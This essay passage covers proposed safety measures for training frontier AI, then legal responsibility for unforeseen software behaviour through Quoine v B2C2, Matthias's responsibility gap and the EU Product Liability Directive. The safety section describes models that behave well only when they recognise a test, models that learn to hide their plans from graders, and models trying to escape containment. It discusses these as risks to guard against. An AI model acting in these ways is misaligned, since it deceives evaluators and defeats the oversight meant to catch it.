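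According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend an alert system that can automatically pause a training run and call the person on duty. They also recommend keeping records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

Other recommendations protect the evidence on which predictions depend. Developers should track how often a model recognises a test, and set a rate at which this blocks further progress. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are poor evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because rewarding innocent-looking reasoning could teach the model to leave out its plans, and staff would lose a useful warning.

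The guidelines do not cover deployment, and critics doubt that they go far enough even for training. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full version a good aspirational list but worries that it relies on enumeration. He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. He thinks following every guideline still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

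The worry about lists is reasonable, because developers can list only the failures they have thought of. Containment partly avoids the problem, since a model that cannot reach the internet cannot attack a company over it, even if nobody imagined such an attack. But whether a model can be kept off the internet depends on how capable it is. OpenAI acknowledges that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

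OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company was using safety cases by November. OpenAI trained frontier models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models try to break out. These trials are good evidence about models no stronger than those that took part, but the model in training may turn out to be stronger.

OpenAI's leaders later proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set threshold of capability. They left open how anyone would enforce this. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing a language model's loss:

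perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.5 gives a perplexity of about 12, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Developers can forecast perplexity as accurately as loss, but it is an equally poor guide to particular abilities, including the ability to escape. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

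### Who is responsible for behaviour nobody foresaw?

When a system does something its maker did not foresee, somebody has to bear the loss. Singapore's courts had to decide who in a dispute about trading software, which ended with the Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program accounted for about 98 percent of the market-making trades, which keep offers available to other traders. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but, through an oversight, did not update the program to match. The program could no longer fetch outside prices and stopped placing orders, so the list of open offers gradually emptied.

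Six days later, the exchange's software calculated from the nearly empty list that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought the currency ether for them at the best available price. The only offers came from B2C2, a trading company, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the market rate. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had entered that price so that his software would have a number to calculate with even if the list was empty. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. The Law Gazette compares this to spending less than $15,000 and receiving $3.7 million. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

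Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. The argument had worked before in Singapore, where a seller advertised a $3,854 printer for $66 by mistake and people ordered 4,086 of them (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019). The seller did not have to supply the buyers who sued, because they had known the price was an error. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades with Quoine's customers while they were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

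The trial judge, Simon Thorley, relied on the claim that the trading programs "do and only do what they have been programmed to do" (quoted in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?*, 2019). He compared them to a blender that saves a cook from mixing by hand, and concluded that the court should examine the programmer's mind. The Court of Appeal agreed by four votes to one. It asked whether Boonen, when he set the price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and meant to take advantage of that. It also considered anything he learned later, up to the moment of the trades.

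Boonen had not known or planned anything of the kind. The majority held that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", and remarked that programmers "are not expected to be prophets". So the judges accepted that the program determines what the machine does, but not that the programmer foresees it. Like Samuel, they traced the machine's apparent intentions to its programmer.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought this let B2C2 keep a windfall that no honest trader would expect to keep. Any human who saw the trades would have realised that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen did the next morning, when he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades. Under the majority's decision, lack of foresight protected B2C2 from the charge of exploiting a mistake, but Quoine had still broken its contract with B2C2,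 even though nobody at Quoine had intended or foreseen the trades.

Thorley expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* places some trained systems in this category because they may give different outputs for the same input. Variable output is the wrong criterion. A trained network that runs under fixed conditions is deterministic by the courts' own definition, yet no programmer could explain from memory why it set a certain price. If Boonen had added a random number to his price, his program would no longer have been deterministic, but his intentions would have been just as easy to discover.

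It matters more whether a person chose the rule that produced the output. If nobody did, a court can still ask what the company learned from testing the system and what it noticed while the system was running. The Court of Appeal's test already covers part of this because it includes the knowledge of whoever is running the program.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines make it impossible to hold anyone responsible in the traditional way. On his account, people are responsible for what they can control, and control requires knowing enough about what will happen. The makers of a learning machine cannot in principle predict its later behaviour, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible for it. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional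 concepts cannot close.

Matthias's argument works best for harm that nobody could have imagined. It fails where the maker can predict harm in the aggregate. A company that knows its triage tool wrongly delays one urgent patient in 1,000 cannot predict which patient will be next, but it knows there will be one if enough people use the tool. It can choose to improve the tool, add a human check or keep it off the market, and it is responsible for that choice. Few people would excuse the owner of a tiger kept in a town just because the owner could not predict whom it would bite.

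Companies may nevertheless find it convenient to describe their systems as autonomous. *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* argues that people can easily use such descriptions to promote the legal conclusion they want. Critics can also hold a company's ignorance of its own system against it. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails with outside approval. In the motion, quoted by thezvi, he complained that OpenAI provides a service "without fully knowing how it works". Some commentators doubted that the motion could succeed.

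Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, liability depends less on what the maker knew. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers harm has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was at fault. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they have to consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

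A maker can still escape liability under the directive by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A maker therefore cannot rely on its own failure to look. The directive also covers only certain losses, such as injury, damage to property, and the destruction of private data. It would not have helped Quoine's customers, whose loss was purely financial.

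Suppose a patient dies after the hospital's triage tool makes her wait. Her family would have to show that the tool was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused her death. They would not have to identify a careless programmer, and the company could not defend itself merely by showing that nobody had predicted what the tool would do in her case.
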